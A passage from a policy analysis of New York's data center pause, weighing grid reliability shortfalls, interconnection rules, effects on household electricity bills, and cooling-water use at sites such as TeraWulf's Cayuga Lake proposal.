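Many of NYISO's warnings are about New York City and its surroundings, while developers want to build many of the large data centers upstate. In the final assessment, the city is short by 400 MW in 2032 and 1,850 MW in 2036. The Lower Hudson Valley, just north of it, is short by 130 MW in 2032 and 1,950 MW in 2036. These amounts overlap with each other and with the statewide shortage, so adding them together would count some of the same megawatts more than once. Popa and Burrell estimate that about 2,000 MW of new supply in the city would probably solve all three problems.

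The warnings of shortages in New York City in 2026 and Long Island in 2027 are weak evidence against upstate data centers. They concern whether those areas could still meet demand after losing a major transmission line or power plant. New York City has limited room for new plants and depends partly on power transmitted from elsewhere. When the lines into the city are full, spare power near Buffalo or Syracuse can't reach it, so an upstate data center can use that power without making the city worse off.

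Popa and Burrell attribute the statewide shortage to a lack of supply across the whole state and say that bottlenecks between regions contribute little. They calculated how much perfectly reliable supply would bring New York back to the standard if it were all added in one of the state's 11 grid zones. For 2033, it was 225 MW in every zone except Long Island, where it was 200 MW. New supply near Buffalo would therefore help as much as new supply in Manhattan. By the same reasoning, new demand near Buffalo would do about as much harm as new demand in Manhattan.

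Location matters more by 2036. New York City would need to add 1,925 MW, while the zone around Rochester would need to add 2,200 MW. No amount of new supply in the Buffalo zone alone would be enough, because the lines could not carry it all to the people who needed it. An extra data center in western New York would then do somewhat less harm than one downstate, but it would still use power that other New Yorkers need. The two planners also warn that upstate New York may not have enough spare power to solve the city's problems with new transmission lines alone.

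Large loads can also overload equipment near where they connect. In the draft results, transformers overheat by the summer of 2031 at West Haverstraw in Rockland County and at Oakdale, near Binghamton. The planners attribute both problems mainly to large loads and other planned changes to the system.

### Nobody checks the total before projects connect

NYISO has no authority to refuse to connect a data center on the grounds that the state lacks the power for it. Its engineers study what a project would do to the high-voltage network, and a committee approves the study. The developer then negotiates a connection agreement with the company that owns the lines, and NYISO is not a party to it.

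Potomac Economics criticizes this process because the study doesn't lead to any binding requirement to upgrade the network and doesn't consider how growth in large loads as a whole would affect the state's supply. Ten data centers could each pass their study even if New York had enough power for only five. The process also has no formal procedure for telling the state and local officials who have a say over siting and connections that another project would make the grid unreliable. Potomac adds that officials can't count on high prices to stop developers in time, since some may keep building anyway.

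NYISO has begun to evaluate large loads in groups when they would connect close together on the network, which should reveal combined effects on nearby lines. Harris Beach Murtha's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* describes further changes under discussion. NYISO also tests total supply in its Reliability Needs Assessment, which is how it found the shortage. But that study covers the projects NYISO expects, and its results don't give anyone the power to delay the next application.

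NYISO must decide which proposed data centers to include in its assessment. If it leaves out one that developers later build, it may discover a shortage too late to fix it. If it includes one that never opens, ratepayers may have to pay to keep old plants running or to get new ones built. Potomac Economics thinks NYISO should stop trying to make room for uncertain projects in advance and instead publish how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take. Utilities and state officials could then set limits or conditions, and data center companies would arrange for the new power plants they need.

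Potomac Economics also found a loophole for customers who promise to be flexible. A cryptocurrency miner can pass its study by saying that it will shut down at peak times. If the owner later converts the site to a use that needs constant power, it is unclear whether anyone could stop the change or require a new study. The firm recommends separate categories for customers who agree to cut their use and those who don't, with faster and cheaper connections for the flexible ones. A customer who wanted to switch categories would need another study.

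These criticisms are among the best evidence for Hochul's claim, since growth is more dangerous when no one is responsible for limiting it. They also concern connection rules, which DEC does not set. The PSC is considering changing those rules in its large-load proceeding.

### Saving power for Micron

Hochul said she wanted to keep the state's limited resources for companies like Micron. Her order exempts manufacturing, so Micron can continue with its chip factory near Syracuse regardless of how much electricity it needs.

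If power runs short in the 2030s and the state cannot serve both factories and data centers, it might reasonably choose the factories. NYISO expects new manufacturers to need about 1,000 MW by 2036. The state would be 1,850 MW short with both the manufacturers and the data centers, but only about 150 MW short without the data centers.

But a megawatt for a chip factory strains the grid at least as much as a megawatt for a data center. NYISO says that chip makers and many data centers may have little ability to cut their use in an emergency. Chip makers run delicate processes around the clock, and an interruption can ruin the products on the line. Some data center operators, though, can delay part of their work. In NYISO's scenario, flexible data centers reduced the 2036 shortage by about 1,000 MW, as much as all the new manufacturers would use.

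Hochul must therefore prefer Micron for what the factory would bring to New York, such as jobs and suppliers. If she only wanted to protect the grid, she would have reason to ask both Micron and data center companies how much power they need at the peak, how much of it they could give up, and who will supply the rest.

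## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Hochul said that data centers drive up costs for ratepayers and added, "I refuse to let those costs be passed on to New Yorkers," as Leib reported. A new data center can raise some parts of a household bill and lower others.

### What a New York bill pays for

Every energy bill in New York has two main parts, supply and delivery, according to New York Focus' *Why Your Energy Bills Are Going Up — Again* (2025). Supply is the cost of producing the power, and delivery is what the local utility charges to bring it to the home. Supply charges mostly pay power plants for energy, the megawatt-hours they generate, and for capacity, their availability when demand peaks. Delivery charges pay for high-voltage transmission lines and the local distribution network of poles, wires and transformers. Bills also include taxes and surcharges, some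 of which fund state energy programs.

Prices in NYISO's wholesale markets determine most of the supply cost. The PSC sets delivery charges in rate cases. A utility asks for an increase to cover its operating costs and new equipment, the parties negotiate, and the commissioners approve a compromise.

Wholesale energy and capacity make up only about 34 percent of the average residential bill, according to *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report*, a presentation by the market monitor Potomac Economics (LeeVanSchaick 2026). The large utilities' supply costs are about 40 percent of the bill, because the utilities buy some power in advance and lose some in the local wires. For the average customer of National Grid, the main upstate utility, generation accounts for 43 percent of the bill, transmission for 8 percent, distribution for 13 percent and everything else for 36 percent, according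 to *Electricity Prices in New York*, by the think tank Third Way. The average residential bill in the state was $156 a month in 2025.

If wholesale energy and capacity prices both rose by 10 percent and utilities passed on the whole increase, the average bill would rise by about 3.4 percent, or $5 a month.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

NYISO, the state's grid operator, calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs at a given moment sets the energy price for all of them. That plant is often gas-fired, according to NYISO's account of recent price rises. A data center that runs day and night forces NYISO to use more expensive plants in more hours. Every customer then pays the higher price, including those hundreds of miles from the site.

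Capacity prices work similarly but can move much further. Capacity is cheap when the state has plenty of spare plants, because their owners compete to sell it. But when the reliability margin is thin, as it was in 2026, a modest increase in peak demand can raise the price of all the capacity utilities buy, most of it from existing plants.

A data center may also need new lines, transformers and substations. It has to pay for local upgrades, but how much it pays for upgrades to the high-voltage network depends on its agreement with the company that owns the lines, as NYISO (2025) told federal regulators. The company will ask the PSC to let it recover the rest of the cost from other customers.

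A new customer can also make the network cheaper for everyone else. Most of a utility's delivery costs, such as poles and substations, don't depend on how much power it sells, so when sales grow faster than costs, the cost per kilowatt-hour falls.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical utility that spends $1 billion a year on its network and delivers 20 TWh. Its average network rate is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A 500 MW data center then opens and uses 90 percent of its full power on average, which adds 3.94 TWh a year:

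500 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 3,942,000 MWh

Suppose the data center requires upgrades that cost $100 million a year, and the utility spreads all its network costs evenly over all its sales. The utility must now collect $1.1 billion on sales of 23.94 TWh, so the rate falls from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 4.6 cents. If the upgrades cost $300 million a year, the rate rises to 5.4 cents. The rate stays at 5 cents if the upgrades cost about $197 million a year, which is what the data center pays toward the network at that rate.

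| Hypothetical case | Network cost per year | Sales (TWh) | Rate (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 20.00 | 5.0 |
| Data center opens, upgrades cost $100 million | $1.1 billion | 23.94 | 4.6 |
| Data center opens, upgrades cost $300 million | $1.3 billion | 23.94 | 5.4 |
| Data center opens at half size, upgrades cost $100 million | $1.1 billion | 21.97 | 5.0 |
| Upgrades cost $100 million, data center never opens | $1.1 billion | 20.00 | 5.5 |

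A household that uses the New York average of 571 kWh a month would save about $2.30 a month in the best of these outcomes and pay about $2.90 a month more in the worst.

Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour for the network than households do, because they connect at high voltage and make little use of neighborhood wires. Assuming equal rates therefore probably overstates the data center's contribution. If it paid 2 cents, it would contribute only $79 million a year, and upgrades of $100 million would raise everyone else's rate to 5.1 cents, even if it opened on time and at full size. If it instead paid the average rate and covered all the upgrades itself, the rate would fall to about 4.2 cents.

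Existing customers save on network costs whenever a new customer pays more than it costs to serve. Regulators have to know both amounts to tell whether a particular data center raises or lowers delivery charges. The example also leaves out energy and capacity prices, which nearly always rise in the short run when a data center adds demand.

### When the data center never arrives

In the last row of the table, the $100 million of upgrades are stranded assets, and households pay half a cent more per kilowatt-hour for equipment that nobody uses. This can also happen more gradually if a data center opens at a fraction of its planned size or closes after a few years, while the utility is still paying for equipment that should last decades.

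A utility can protect its other customers by making the developer pay before construction starts. It can also require a long contract or a minimum bill, so that the data center owes money even if it uses little power. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments.

Power plants carry less of this risk for New York households than power lines do. NYISO points out in its 2026 annual report that private developers, rather than consumers, bear the risk of a bad investment in the state's wholesale markets. If a company builds a gas plant for data centers that never open, its shareholders lose money, and other customers may get cheaper power.

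However, the *2025 State of the Market Report* warns that ratepayers do pay if NYISO keeps old plants open or has new ones built for data centers that never arrive.

### Why New York's rates have already risen

New York's residential rates reportedly rose 44 percent from 2020 to 2025, against 32 percent nationally. *Energy Data February 2026* (2026), from the Albany think tank Empire Center, also shows a faster rise in New York, where the average residential price in November 2025 was 47.1 percent higher than in 2019, an increase 10.6 percentage points larger than the national one. The size of the gap is less certain, because one month earlier Empire Center (2026) put New York's increase at 45 percent and the gap at only 5 points.

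New York's electricity prices were high long before the AI boom. In 2001, New Yorkers paid 80 percent more than the national average. The difference narrowed to 40 percent by 2019, then grew to 49 percent by late 2025.

Data centers probably account for at most a small part of the recent rise in household bills. The roughly 500 MW of large loads that entered service in the past decade could use at most 4.4 TWh a year, about 3 percent of the state's 2025 electricity use.

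LeeVanSchaick attributes the rise in residential bills mainly to transmission and distribution charges. New York Focus reached the same conclusion about the past decade and found that delivery was still the fastest-growing part of the bill. Moneywise reported that National Grid's electric delivery charges will rise 31 percent under a three-year plan that the PSC approved.

Wholesale prices have also risen. In 2025, energy prices were 66 to 79 percent higher than in 2024, depending on the region. LeeVanSchaick attributes the increase mainly to natural gas, which cost 60 to 110 percent more, especially in winter. Other causes were higher peak demand in summer and winter, less hydroelectric power, more exports to Quebec and a change in how NYISO kept plants in reserve. Over a longer period, power plants have also had to pay more for carbon allowances under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative,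 which caps power plant emissions in the Northeast.

Capacity charges rose 38 percent outside New York City in 2025 but were roughly flat in the city. The state had required utilities to buy more reserve capacity, and less capacity was available from neighboring grids.

New York's data centers could have contributed directly to only one item on these lists, higher peak demand, and the state had very few large data centers. Third Way's *What's Driving Up New York's Electricity Bills* notes that every part of the bill has gone up, including the cost of the electricity itself. By February, customers of NYSEG, another upstate utility, were paying 29 cents per kWh, about 70 percent more than the national average.

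If Hochul meant that data centers had already raised New Yorkers' bills, the evidence contradicts her. Increases in delivery charges did raise bills, and her own appointees to the Public Service Commission approved many of those increases. If she meant that data centers raise bills where many of them open, the relevant evidence comes from the neighboring grid.

### What happened in PJM

PJM, the grid to New York's south and west, includes northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the country. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available for a year, and it pays nearly all the plants it selects the price of the last offer it accepts. That price rose more than ninefold from one auction to the next, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Prices in the next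 three auctions were even higher, and would have risen further without a temporary cap.

| Year of service (from June) | Capacity price ($ per MW per day) | Data center demand in PJM's forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 7,927 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 11,993 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 17,071 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 21,470 |

The demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. To estimate how much of the cost data centers caused, the monitor's analysts compare each auction's actual result with the result they calculate for the same auction without data centers in the demand forecast.

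Data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the auction that PJM held in the summer of 2026, or 38.2 percent of the $16.4 billion total. Over four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent. The 21,470 MW of data center demand in the latest forecast equals about 16 percent of the capacity that PJM bought, but data centers' share of the cost was much larger because they raised the price of all the capacity.

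Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculated that data centers added $6.5 billion to the cost of the 2027/28 auction, a 65.5 percent increase over what it would have cost without them. That amount is 40 percent of the auction's actual total cost.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centers that had not been built but could open by June 2027, Utility Dive reported. PJM normally buys capacity about three years ahead, so its forecasts matter more than the data centers already in operation. Customers will have paid for the planned sites' capacity even if some of them never open.

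The monitor's method may overstate or understate the data centers' effect. It removes their demand but keeps the same offers from power plants. Without data centers, some owners would probably have closed old plants, and prices would have fallen less than the calculation suggests. But the price cap also hides part of the data centers' effect. Without the cap, the 2026/27 auction would have cost $19.3 billion, about $3.2 billion more than it did.

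Households don't pay the whole $16.4 billion at auction prices. PJM (2026) pointed out that some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which shield their customers from those prices.

Monitoring Analytics has also calculated how data centers affected the total wholesale cost of power. In the first half of 2026 that cost was $114.50 per MWh, and it would have been $103.40 without the data centers' effect on capacity. The difference of $11.11 is about 1.1 cents per kWh, or $6.30 a month for a household that uses as much electricity as the average New York home.

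The total was $76.16 a year earlier, so most of the $38.34 increase had other causes. Energy prices account for $23.47 of it. Data centers probably contributed to higher energy prices as well, but the monitor's figure covers only capacity, as Utility Dive (2026) noted. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were also raising customers' energy and transmission costs.

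PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes a 6,517 MW capacity shortfall to both an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and trouble in global supply chains. High prices should attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. But New Jersey's investigators found that investors were holding back because they could not tell how many data centers would open or how PJM would change its rules.

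### How far the comparison applies to New York

New York also has a capacity market with tight supply, but it differs from PJM's in ways that make PJM's dollar figures a poor forecast for New York.

The most important difference is probably when utilities buy capacity. New York's utilities buy it for the coming season or month. Potomac Economics' *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2025) describes how NYISO annually updates its demand curves, which determine how much buyers pay at each level of supply and apply to one year at a time. A data center that might open in three years therefore has little direct effect on what New Yorkers pay today. It raises the capacity price once it is running or about to run, when it also pays a share of the cost.

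New York also expects less demand from data centers than PJM does. NYISO forecasts 1,700 MW in 2036, about 5 percent of the state's 2025 peak, while PJM already plans for a much larger share by 2028. New York has separate capacity prices for different parts of the state, which is why charges could stay flat in New York City in 2025 while they rose sharply elsewhere. A cluster of data centers upstate would put upward pressure mainly on the capacity price that upstate households pay.

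Forecasts can still affect New York's prices indirectly. LeeVanSchaick found that NYISO's planners assume higher demand and later completion of new projects than is assumed in the capacity market, and recommended closing the gap by raising the market's target surplus. That would raise capacity prices, although LeeVanSchaick also proposed changes to offset the cost.

The strongest reason to expect a PJM-like increase is that new power plants would lose money in New York at recent prices. LeeVanSchaick calculated that a new gas turbine would earn too little to cover its costs, and that batteries would too without more subsidies. If data centers use up the existing surplus, prices will have to rise before anyone has a reason to build more, and other customers will pay those prices too. Data center companies could avoid this by contracting directly with new plants.

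### Studies that found growth lowered rates

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, analyzed the main causes of state price trends in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, as the American Public Power Association reported. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for other factors.

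A correlation like this doesn't show that growth caused the lower prices. Companies that use a lot of power look for states where it is cheap, and expensive power drives customers away. Either effect could produce the same pattern even if each new data center raised rates.

Watten and colleagues used the original 1947 interstate highway plan to try to isolate differences in data center growth that cheap power did not cause. Data centers need fast fiber-optic connections, and companies laid much of the country's fiber along interstate highways, so states with more highway miles in the plan tended to attract more data centers. Today's electricity prices could not have influenced a plan drawn in 1947. The researchers also controlled for population and the size of each state's economy, which highways affect too. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit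 that gets much of its money from utilities.

They found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered its residential rates by about 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They attribute this partly to the fixed costs in the worked example. They also argue that lasting growth in demand leads companies to build new power plants, which have tended to be cheaper than the average existing plant.

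The study is good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, rate increases were close to the national average. California's rates rose almost 40 percent with little data center growth, largely because of wildfire costs.

The study's finding that data center growth lowered residential rates is more solid than its estimates of how much. Watten and colleagues say in a short brief on the study that this growth lowered average residential rates by 6 percent from 2019 to 2024, but they calculate that figure by applying their estimate for the full decade to those five years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3 percent. They found no immediate effect from new data centers, which suggests that any savings take years to arrive.

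The study also provides little evidence about New York in particular. Its main estimate comes from comparing states within the same region, and New York is the only state in its region as the study defines it. New York's data therefore have almost no effect on the estimate.

The data end in 2024, which is the bigger problem for a forecast. PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. National retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation that year, after years of roughly keeping pace with it, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

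PJM's experience and the EPRI study are consistent if the effect depends on how easily companies can build new supply. Watten and colleagues make the same point, warning that gas turbine backlogs, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and federal permit delays could reverse their result, as could data centers that use less power than utilities prepared for. New York has several of these problems and a thin supply margin, so it looks more like PJM in 2026 than like the average state in 2019.

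### The 267 percent figure

In a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of places across the United States, some areas close to data centers had prices as much as 267 percent higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). The figure has been cited in the debate as the increase near Virginia's data centers, but it is the top of a national range, not an average for Virginia or for places near data centers in general.

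The starting date also makes the increase look larger. Futurism reported that the comparison begins in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. Prices would have risen a good deal from that low point even without data centers. The analysis shows where prices rose, but not how much of the increase came from data centers rather than fuel costs or crowded transmission lines.

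The wholesale price at one point on the grid has little effect on the bills of people who live nearby, because utilities buy power for a large area, often under contracts signed well in advance, and charge everyone in a customer class the same rate. Wholesale costs make up a third of a bill in New York, so a 267 percent increase in all of them would raise the bill by about 90 percent. Virginia's residential rates did not rise nearly that much through 2024.

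### A rough size for the effect in New York

None of these sources predicts how much data centers will add to a New York bill, but a model of Texas gives some idea of the scale. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated what would happen if developers completed all 371 data centers they had announced in the state, with a total demand of 38.9 GW, by 2030. They worked out which power plants and lines Texas would need to add and traced the costs to residential customers.

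In the model's main case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges caused the other 32 percent. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather. It fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when the data centers paid no share of the transmission costs.

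With only a quarter of the announced data center demand, higher wholesale prices still added 0.67 cents, 60 percent as much as with all of it. A state that expects most of its proposed data centers to fail therefore can't assume that the cost will shrink in proportion.

A quarter of the Texas projects would raise that state's peak demand by about 11 percent. NYISO expects large loads of all kinds to raise New York's by as much as about 9 percent by 2040. If prices responded as in Texas, the average New York household would pay nearly $4 more a month, or about 2.5 percent of its 2025 bill. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the increase in New York could well be larger, because Texas has no capacity market and its companies build power plants and lines much faster than New York's do.

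Savings on the network could offset an increase of that size. In the worked example, a data center that paid for its own upgrades lowered the network rate by about 0.8 cents per kWh, slightly more than the 0.67 cents added by wholesale prices. But the savings would go mainly to customers of the utility that served the data center, and only after the PSC passed them on in a rate case. Higher wholesale prices would affect customers across a much wider area. A data center near Buffalo could lower a nearby family's bill while raising the bill of a family in Albany that has a different utility or no data centers in its area.

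## Whether data centers deplete water, land and clean air

Hochul wanted the pause to protect New York's natural resources, "especially our water supply," Inside Climate News reported. She also objected to data centers' land use, noise and carbon emissions.

Some of these harms deplete a resource, and others are local nuisances. A data center depletes a resource if it uses the resource faster than nature replaces it, such as by overpumping an aquifer, or takes it out of use for decades, such as by paving a farm field. Noise is a nuisance because it can make a home miserable but ends when the fans stop. A town can also make the operator quiet the fans after the site opens, whereas fining the operator wouldn't refill an aquifer.

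### How cooling uses water

Data centers have to move the heat from their chips outdoors. In evaporative cooling, warm water trickles through a tower while fans blow air across it. Each liter that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kWh of heat. The operator must replace that water, and also drain and replace some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it.

A developer who promises closed-loop cooling may still use a lot of water. A closed loop recirculates the same fluid past the chips, but the fluid has to release its heat somewhere. Some closed loops pass the heat to a second stream of water that evaporates in a tower, so they can use as much water as any other evaporative system. Others run the fluid through dry coolers, which work like car radiators and evaporate nothing.

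Dry cooling usually needs more electricity. A radiator can't cool the fluid below the temperature of the outdoor air, so on hot days, when the grid has the least power to spare, the operator has to run the fans harder or switch on refrigeration equipment. If dry cooling added 5 percent to the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects data centers to use in 2036, the state would need another 85 MW, which is a fifth of its reliability margin in the summer of 2026.

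Power plants use water too. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates very roughly 0.8 liters per kWh, while wind and solar farms use almost none. A data center with dry coolers can therefore still cause water to evaporate at a power plant, perhaps from a river a hundred miles away.

### From megawatts to gallons

Engineers compare data centers by their water usage effectiveness, the liters of water a site uses for each kWh its computing equipment uses. Lower is better. The measure leaves out water used at power plants.

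At 1.8 liters per kWh, a site whose computers draw 50 MW around the clock uses about 0.57 million gallons a day:

50,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 liters = 2,160,000 liters

A 500 MW site uses ten times as much, about 5.7 million gallons. Both figures are slightly too high if the 50 or 500 MW includes the power for cooling.

Based on the physics of evaporation, 1.8 liters is probably near the top of the realistic range. Removing 1 kWh of heat takes about 1.5 liters of evaporation. If the operator also drains one liter for every four that evaporate, the total is almost 1.9. A site that uses 1.8 liters is therefore removing nearly all its heat by evaporation, all year. New York's winters are cold enough that an operator could use dry cooling for much of the year.

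Dry coolers use far less water. The developer TeraWulf wants to build a data center beside Cayuga Lake in the town of Lansing, and the first version of its plan called for 300,000 gallons to fill the cooling loop of a 138 MW site. Even if the company replaced all that water every year, the site would use about 0.001 liters per kWh.

| Cooling design | Liters per kWh | 50 MW site (gallons a day) | 500 MW site (gallons a day) |
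|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative all year | 1.8 | 570,000 | 5.7 million |
| Evaporative a quarter of the time, otherwise dry | 0.45 | 143,000 | 1.4 million |
| Dry closed loop, refilled once a year | 0.001 | 300 | 3,000 |

The daily figures are averages over the year. A site that evaporates water only in summer still uses the full 570,000 gallons on a hot day, when streams are low and people are watering their gardens.

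The Bolton Point water system, which serves Lansing and nearby communities, produced an average of 2.56 million gallons a day in 2022 and can normally produce 9 million, according to Earls and Kreps (2025), in *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus*. A 50 MW data center with evaporative cooling would raise the system's average output by 22 percent. A 500 MW one would more than triple it, to about 8.3 million gallons a day, leaving little spare capacity for a dry summer or a large fire.

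Old power plants withdrew much more water than a data center would. The former coal plant on the Lansing site had a permit to take 245 million gallons a day from the lake, 43 times as much as a 500 MW data center with evaporative cooling would need. But the plant returned most of its water to the lake, warmer than before, while a cooling tower evaporates most of what it takes. If the plant withdrew water at that limit and returned all but 2 percent, it consumed 4.9 million gallons a day, slightly less than the data center would withdraw.

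### When a site would drain the local supply

Hochul said that data centers need "millions of gallons of water." Any large site that cools by evaporating water uses that much in a year. A 50 MW site that evaporates water all year uses about 208 million gallons, and such a site would need to be about 175 MW to use two million gallons a day. A 50 MW site with dry coolers would use less than one million gallons a year.

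Her claim that data centers are "draining the local supplies" does not hold for a large lake. Cayuga Lake covers about 66 square miles and, according to the Cayuga Lake Watershed Network (2026), a local nonprofit, collects water from 860 square miles. If TeraWulf changed its design and cooled a 300 MW site entirely by evaporating lake water, it would use about 3.4 million gallons a day. Over a year, that adds up to about an inch of the lake's depth, which rain and streams would replace.

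Data centers can have a greater effect where water comes from a small aquifer. The Batavian, a news site in western New York, reported on a state permit that let Seneca Power take up to 698,400 gallons a day, about as much as a 61 MW evaporative data center would use. A city official said that the aquifer, Batavia's main source of drinking water, was at a historic low and that customers could face shortages, depending on demand and the weather. Seneca Power runs a power plant, but a data center taking the same amount of water would have the same effect on the aquifer.

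Hochul's claim is therefore plausible for large sites that use evaporative cooling and rely on small aquifers, streams or town water systems with little spare capacity. It is wrong for sites with dry coolers and for almost any site on a lake as large as Cayuga. The coalition NY Renews (2026) similarly claimed that data centers "use huge amounts of fresh water," without distinguishing between cooling designs.

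A data center can also harm a lake without draining it. If an operator uses lake water once and returns it warm, the heat can affect fish and algae. *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers' effects* (2026) reports that a lake protection group asked the state to study lake temperatures and aquatic life as well as water supplies.

### Which withdrawals need a state permit

DEC requires a permit for any system that can withdraw 100,000 gallons of water a day or more, based on the system's maximum capacity under section 601.2 of the state's environmental regulations. Farms, by contrast, need a permit or registration only if they withdraw an average of 100,000 gallons a day over 30 days, according to the Great Lakes Commission (2026), an agency of the states around the lakes.

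A data center with evaporative cooling reaches the permit threshold at about 9 MW, so any such site covered by Hochul's order would need a permit to pump its own water. Section 601.10 requires applicants to address whether their withdrawal would cause significant environmental harm, alone or together with other withdrawals. DEC can therefore consider the combined effect of adding another data center to a river that already supplies several.

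A data center that buys town water usually avoids this review because section 601.3 applies the rules to whoever runs the withdrawal system, which is the water utility. Under section 601.6, the changes for which a utility needs a new permit include extending its mains into a new service area, expanding its capacity to withdraw water, and contracting to sell 10,000 gallons a day or more to a commercial or industrial customer outside its approved area. Even a 1 MW data center with evaporative cooling would use that much.

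A utility that already has enough pumps and pipes can supply a new data center in its approved service area with millions of gallons a day without asking DEC for a new permit. DEC examined the utility's total withdrawal when it granted the original permit, so the river or lake has some protection. But DEC may have expected the spare capacity to go to new homes over several decades, and one data center could take it all within a year. The data center would also have no withdrawal application for DEC to delay under Hochul's order.

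The order requires DEC to complete a water report by July 14, 2027, covering its regulations, policies, reporting requirements and guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig. DEC could most usefully settle whether a utility should need its approval before serving a very large customer within the utility's own area. It could also recommend limits for dry periods, or separate reporting of how much water data centers withdraw and how much they evaporate, or it could conclude that the present rules are good enough.

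The Act that lawmakers have proposed would instead create a separate class of water rates for data centers, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Higher rates would encourage developers to choose dry cooling, but they would not stop a company willing to pay them from depleting a stream.

### The proposal beside Cayuga Lake

The Lansing site is a former coal plant, built in the 1950s and closed in 2019. TeraWulf began as a bitcoin mining company and now converts old power plant sites into data centers. It signed an 80-year lease for about 183 acres at the Lansing site.

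TeraWulf has changed its plan several times. In September 2025 it asked the town to review a first phase of 138 MW, with a possible expansion to 400 MW. In November 2026 it replaced a four-building plan with a single building of about 332,000 square feet and up to about 300 MW, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). The company now says the air-cooled closed loop would take no water from Cayuga Lake for routine cooling and return none.

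Cornell University professors Earls and Kreps assessed the first phase and say they took no direction from TeraWulf on their findings. They expected the 300,000-gallon fill to come from Bolton Point, followed by much smaller top-offs. This one-time fill is about 12 percent of Bolton Point's average daily production. If the 300 MW design needs a fill in proportion to its capacity, it would take about 650,000 gallons, or a quarter of a day's production. Bolton Point draws from Cayuga Lake, so the site would still use a little lake water indirectly.

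Earls and Kreps also say that water use would fall by more than 99.6 percent, but they compare the data center's use with the most water the coal plant was allowed to take, and that plant has been closed since 2019. For current residents, the data center would slightly increase water use. Their other finding, that Bolton Point has plenty of water for the project, is well supported for the dry-cooled design.

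TeraWulf's Lake Mariner data center in Somerset, New York, which is also on the site of an old coal plant, already uses closed-loop cooling with a small amount of utility water each day, according to Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*.

Many of the objections concern whether TeraWulf will keep to the plan. The report *TeraWulf secures 80-year lease for 400 MW data center expansion* listed an "industrial-scale water intake system" among the site's features. After the plant there closed, the site's owner, Cayuga Operating Company, kept its right to withdraw lake water. The Community Science Institute (2026), a nonprofit water-testing lab in Ithaca, asked DEC why a closed plant with no boilers still needed about 1 million gallons a day, and whether a data center could use the same permit.

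The Cayuga Lake Watershed Network wrote that the owner had admitted it did not need the water and was using it to keep the old permit active. The group asked DEC to revoke the permit and make the owner apply again.

In April 2026, DEC cut the site's limit on withdrawals from Cayuga Lake from 245 million gallons a day to 1 million. *State slashes Cayuga Lake water withdrawals by 99% in major decision* (2026) reported that, according to officials, the permit covered only current operations and no future data center. The rules support them, since they require a new permit for any more than incidental change in how a large withdrawal system is used. The owner has also told the town that it will give up all its lake permits if the data center goes ahead as proposed. The town could make that promise more reliable by writing it into any approval.

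Other residents worry about water quality. In comments published by the Town of Lansing (2025), one wrote that people near data centers elsewhere had complained of "brown, unpotable water." A dry closed loop would be unlikely to discolor tap water, because almost nothing flows in or out of it once it is full. It could still leak the antifreeze or corrosion-preventing chemicals that such loops often contain.

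The old plant's coal ash may be a bigger danger to the lake. The watershed group asked DEC how it knew that runoff from the site was clean, given that the plant's owners had stored coal and ash there. Any construction there could disturb polluted soil. TeraWulf says the single-building plan needs less excavation and grading.

Earls and Kreps estimated that the project's first phase would also create about 75 permanent jobs and increase the site's annual property tax payments from less than $50,000 to $8.7 million.

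*Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026) reports that Hochul's order prompted the town to reconsider the project. On November 18 the Town Board voted 3 to 2 to ban data centers. The ban may not take effect because some landowners signed a protest against it, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban as landowner protest puts outcome* (2026). If they own at least 20 percent of the affected land, state law requires four votes instead of three.

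TeraWulf says the order will not stop the project, while readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), a press release from opponents of the project, calls the order's effect "unclear." The cooling design may be part of the reason, because a site that takes no water from the lake and returns no cooling water to it avoids two of the permits that DEC could otherwise hold up.

### Land

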